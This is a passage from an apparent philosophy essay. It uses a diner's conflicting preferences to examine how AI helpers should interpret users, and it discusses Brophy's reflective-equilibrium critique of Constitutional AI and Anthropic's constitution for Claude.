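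A waiter can bring Mara the cake she orders without deciding what she really wants, and he has done nothing wrong if she regrets it. Suppose that diners, restaurants and software firms agree on a similar standard for helpers: "Place the order the customer gives you. If she set herself a limit earlier, remind her once." Someone who accepts the choice model and someone who accepts the statement model could both agree to this, perhaps because they think that adults should be free to make small mistakes, or that firms shouldn't police people's dinners. The helper can then follow the standard without deciding which model is right about Mara.

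Agreement on a standard avoids part of the problem because it replaces the question of what Mara prefers with the question of how a helper may treat her. Other people have a legitimate say in the second question and can argue about it in public. But the standard still affects how much authority her afternoon and evening preferences each have. Under "remind her once", she gets the cake she wants in the evening. If the stakeholders had chosen "a limit can't be lifted until the next morning", her afternoon preference would prevail. The choice of standard affects her dinner in much the same way as the choice of model.

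Mara is also one of the stakeholders. She would vote for the binding limit at three in the afternoon and for the reminder at nine, so anyone who wants her agreement has to decide which vote counts. With thousands of diners voting, her change of mind has little effect on the result, but then other people are mostly making the decision. They may also have voted in the afternoon, and might have voted differently in the evening.

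The proposal seems strongest for narrow jobs, where a standard can cover nearly everything the system needs to know. A good general-purpose assistant presumably has to find out what a person wants and help her get it. If the standard requires this without specifying how to interpret her, the assistant again has to choose a preference model.

### Revising the standards

A standard that people agree on today may work badly in cases they didn't foresee. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, proposes handling this with wide reflective equilibrium. He thinks developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, already do something similar. The text a model first learns from contains unfiltered moral opinions. People's ratings of its answers resemble considered judgements, and its trained habits resemble principles. Testers who try to make it misbehave are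 looking for cases that don't fit.

Brophy's main criticism concerns Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and revise its own answers using a written list of principles. In his view the adjustment runs mostly one way, because the model revises its answers to fit the principles, but troublesome answers don't lead to changes in the principles. He suggests measuring how well a model's judgements fit its principles and background theories, and having people review the principles whenever conflicts persist. He reports no experiment with this proposal.

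The comparison has a weak point. Background theories are supposed to have support of their own, so that they can correct a person's principles. Brophy counts a model's constitution among both the principles and the background theories, though he accepts that for the model it is a set of instructions from its designers, with no independent support. So a model whose answers fit its constitution has not passed an independent test. Brophy also says that the designers, not the model, do the real reflecting.

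He accepts that different processes could produce incompatible models that each count as aligned. He suggests comparing the models by criteria such as explanatory power, trying several constitutions, or letting the public decide. That could work for choosing among published constitutions. But like reflective equilibrium in general, a measure of fit doesn't determine whether a designer should change a principle or discount Mara's order when the two conflict.

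Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, describe the values and behaviour that Anthropic now intends for its model Claude.

The document plays a central part in Claude's training. One of its lead authors is Joe Carlsmith, who doubted that an idealised self could settle what a person values. Several Claude models are also credited as contributors. This slightly complicates Brophy's division between designers who reflect and models that don't, though the credit doesn't show how much the models contributed.

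Anthropic's summary of Claude's constitution describes a mix of rules and character. The constitution's central aim is for Claude to be good and wise and to use judgement in real situations. Anthropic may also add guidelines on particular subjects, such as medical advice. It wants Claude to put these ahead of general helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution as a whole. This ranking settles some conflicts in advance, and Anthropic chose it, not the user. Where the constitution relies on Claude's judgement, training has shaped that judgement too. If Mara asked such a system to handle her dinners and later complained about the result, the designers could treat her complaint as evidence for revising the standard. But they would have to decide whether to listen to the Mara who complained or the one who had ordered the cake.
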